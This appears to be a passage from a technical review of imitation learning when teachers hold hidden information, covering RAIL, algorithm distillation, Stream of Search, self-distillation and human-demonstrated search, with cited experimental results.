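The object-level expert always performed best among the experts, but the student that imitated the room-level expert did best among the students at all four step limits tested. The likely reason is the same averaging problem that the robot with three drawers had. From the same starting view, the object-level expert turns left in one home and right in another, depending on targets the student can't see. The room-level expert's choices depend mostly on things the student could see or learn from other homes.

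The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because the experts also differ in whether they plan by room or by object and in how they carry out their plans. Meher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing a room-level expert that knows what every room contains. The lead over the frontier expert's student at 2,000 steps is uncertain, because the 95% intervals extend about seven points either way. When the training examples omitted the number of steps left, the lead over the object-level student at 2,000 steps shrank from 7.2 points to 1.7, but at 400 steps it was still 9.4.

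The best student also remained 25 points below its own expert at 2,000 steps. At the two longest limits, more than 90% of its forward moves covered ground it had already crossed. The experts keep an explicit map, while the student relies on its memory of video of the home, and its off-policy training contained few examples of how to recover from its own detours.

### Teachers adapted to their students

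In the experiments above, a person decided what to withhold. *RAIL* describes how to learn what to withhold by using a simulator, where the designers can record what the teacher and student would each observe at the same moment.

One network turns the teacher's observation into a code, and another does the same for the student's. The networks are trained to make codes from the same moment similar and codes from different moments different. Information that only the teacher has can't help with this matching, so the teacher's code tends to lose it. The teacher then learns a policy from reward, with its code as the only input. The student uses that policy with codes from its own observations, so it doesn't need a separate round of imitation.

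In the Corners test, the agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid, and the goal is in one of the four corners. Only the teacher observes the goal's position, but the 60-step limit leaves enough time to visit all four corners, which takes 28 steps. A fully informed teacher walks straight to the goal, and students that copied it succeeded in 24% of episodes with cloning and 38% with DAgger. With the shared code, both teacher and student succeeded in every episode.

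The researchers tested whether the code hid the goal by training another network to guess the correct corner from the teacher's code at the start. The network was right 25.4% of the time, about chance level. When the researchers let reward training change the code too, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28%. The teacher had evidently recovered its private information, because that information helped it earn reward.

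An earlier method, Student-Informed Teacher Training, penalises the teacher for behaviour the student can't match:

$$\max_{\pi_T}\; J(\pi_T) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)\big],$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the policies of teacher and student. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, a forerunner of the shared-code method, notes that the weight $\alpha$ is hard to tune. The penalty can also weaken the teacher. On a simulated control task called QuarterCheetah, the penalised teacher earned 963, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher. The student with the shared code earned 2,510.

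Like DREAM, these methods need a reward, because the teacher has to learn how to search on its own. On Corners, reinforcement learning directly from the student's observations also succeeded every time, so the teacher was not needed there. In a three-dimensional room where the agent collects health boxes, the shared code raised success from 78% to 98%. But the code describes only the current observation, so anything the student saw earlier, such as a payout in a bandit, would be lost unless the observation included a record of it.

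### Copying a learner's whole history

A reinforcement learning algorithm is another demonstrator that starts without knowing the latent. It acts almost at random at first and improves as it finds out what earns reward. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recorded this whole process on many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the preceding history, which spanned several episodes. The training loss is the same as in behavioural cloning, but to predict accurately, the network must reproduce the improvement from one episode to the next.

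Like the decision-pretrained transformer, the trained network adapts to a new task only through its growing history. Laskin and colleagues tested it in Dark Room and in a harder version with an invisible key and door, where fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks occurred in training. The network learned to solve new tasks nearly optimally. Its final performance matched that of RL², which had trained for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional water maze, it came within 13% of RL².

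An otherwise identical network that trained only on expert episodes failed to explore in most of these tasks. When the researchers started both networks with part of a learner's history, the expert-trained network roughly maintained the level of play in that history, while the other kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

In a ten-armed bandit experiment, the better arms were nearly always odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test. The distilled network still did almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound method it was distilled from, while RL² did not. A network that has copied a general search method may therefore cope better with a change in the tasks than one trained to maximise reward on the old ones.

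The network also learned faster than the algorithm it copied. In Dark Room, 100 copies of the source agent gathered experience for a shared learning process, but each recorded history contained only one copy's experience. Each copy seemed to improve unusually fast because it benefited from the other 99. In principle this reintroduces some self-delusion, since each copy's actions reflected information about the goal that was missing from its history. The good results suggest that the effect was small.

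*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that making such recordings may require thousands of separate reinforcement learning runs, and that the network's ability to adapt can fade as training continues. The history in the network's input must also be long enough to show improvement. Laskin and colleagues needed two to four episodes to get nearly optimal learning.

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) addresses the length problem by compressing older history into a small memory. In one test, a stretch of meaningless steps separated two sets of 50 bandit pulls. A network with a short input lost the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. One with a long input handled 50 meaningless steps, the number used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. The network with compressed memory matched the source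 algorithm at both longer delays.

Ma and colleagues describe algorithm distillation as posterior sampling, because the trained network's policy has the form

$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h_t)\,\pi_{\text{source}}(a \mid h_t, \theta).$$

But the source algorithm chooses actions from the history alone, so $\pi_{\text{source}}$ doesn't depend on $\theta$ and the sum reduces to $\pi_{\text{source}}(a \mid h_t)$. The network therefore explores like posterior sampling only if the source algorithm does. In the key-and-door task, where Ma and colleagues' source algorithm was far from optimal, both kinds of distilled network did worse than a decision-pretrained transformer, whose training data includes the best actions.

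### Searches with their mistakes left in

Written solutions usually omit the failed attempts that led to them, so a language model trained on these solutions is in effect copying a fully informed expert. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead trained models on the whole search, including the failed attempts.

"Stream of Search (SoS): Learning to Search in Language" uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, the player can subtract 36 + 44 from 74 + 24. Twelve simple search programs wrote out 500,000 searches as text, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. A model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, while an identical model trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 25.73%.

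The model that learned to search did slightly worse than the programs it imitated did on average, although it also had to do the arithmetic itself. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further, either by rewarding correct answers or by having it imitate its own successful searches. Either method raised its accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve.

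*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on written searches with models trained only on solutions, giving both the same amount of computation. This is fairer to the models trained on solutions, which can make many short attempts with the computation needed for one long search. The model trained on solutions did better at Countdown, while the one trained on searches did better at Sudoku. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that someone can check the answers.

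On Countdown, the search model also copied its source closely, tending to make more mistakes on the problems where the search program had made more. The other model usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Training on 32 different search strategies helped, but the model's success rate only approached theirs. Reinforcement learning then let the search model find better strategies. It also improved the other model's single attempts, but made its repeated attempts less useful.

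The length of the searches is also a practical obstacle. Gandhi and colleagues report that a search with five numbers can run to 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Gandhi's group kept the searches short with rules of thumb, which made them less successful. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) adds that a model trained on exploration may search at length even when a problem is easy.

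Removing signs of doubt from training examples can make a model less accurate. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers told models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then trained each model on 800 of its own correct answers. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. All four figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a very small test.

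*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a related effect in on-policy self-distillation. The more the teacher's extra information reveals, the less doubt the student expresses and the shorter its answers become. This coincides with better results on science questions, tool use and programming, but worse ones in mathematics. The paper suggests that the difference depends on how well the training problems cover the test problems. That would fit the maze experiments, where copying informed players worked on familiar levels but failed on new ones.

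### The imitator inherits the search

An agent that imitates people who search can search only as well as they do. Suppose only 30% of the people in front of the two doors notice and read the sign, and the rest guess. A perfect clone then reads the sign in 30% of episodes. With 1,000 steps and a reading penalty of 5, it earns about 649 on average, while an agent that always reads the sign earns 995. Training on more recordings of the same people would only make an imitator match the 30% rate more closely.

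Researchers also have to decide what to hide from the demonstrator, and the right choice differs between tasks. Zisselman and colleagues hid distant corridors from the demonstrator in the maze task and the hole in the peg task. They warn that the demonstrator won't explore if too little is hidden and will move almost at random if too much is, and they leave finding the best balance to future work. Meher and colleagues suggest hiding whatever the student can discover only by acting, but they have tested this only in indoor search.

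People may also be poor at demonstrating a search. *BEAC* (Tahara and Matsubara, 2025) studied a robot that has to remove a rock buried in sand. Demonstrators who had to find the rock and move it at the same time acted inconsistently and found the work mentally demanding. *BEAC* therefore used a simple exploration rule written in advance. The demonstrator let the rule run, watched the result, and switched to manual control when it was time to move the rock. The robot learned when to switch and how to move the rock, and it performed better than with the other methods tested. The exploration rule stayed fixed, so the robot could not learn a better way to look for the rock.
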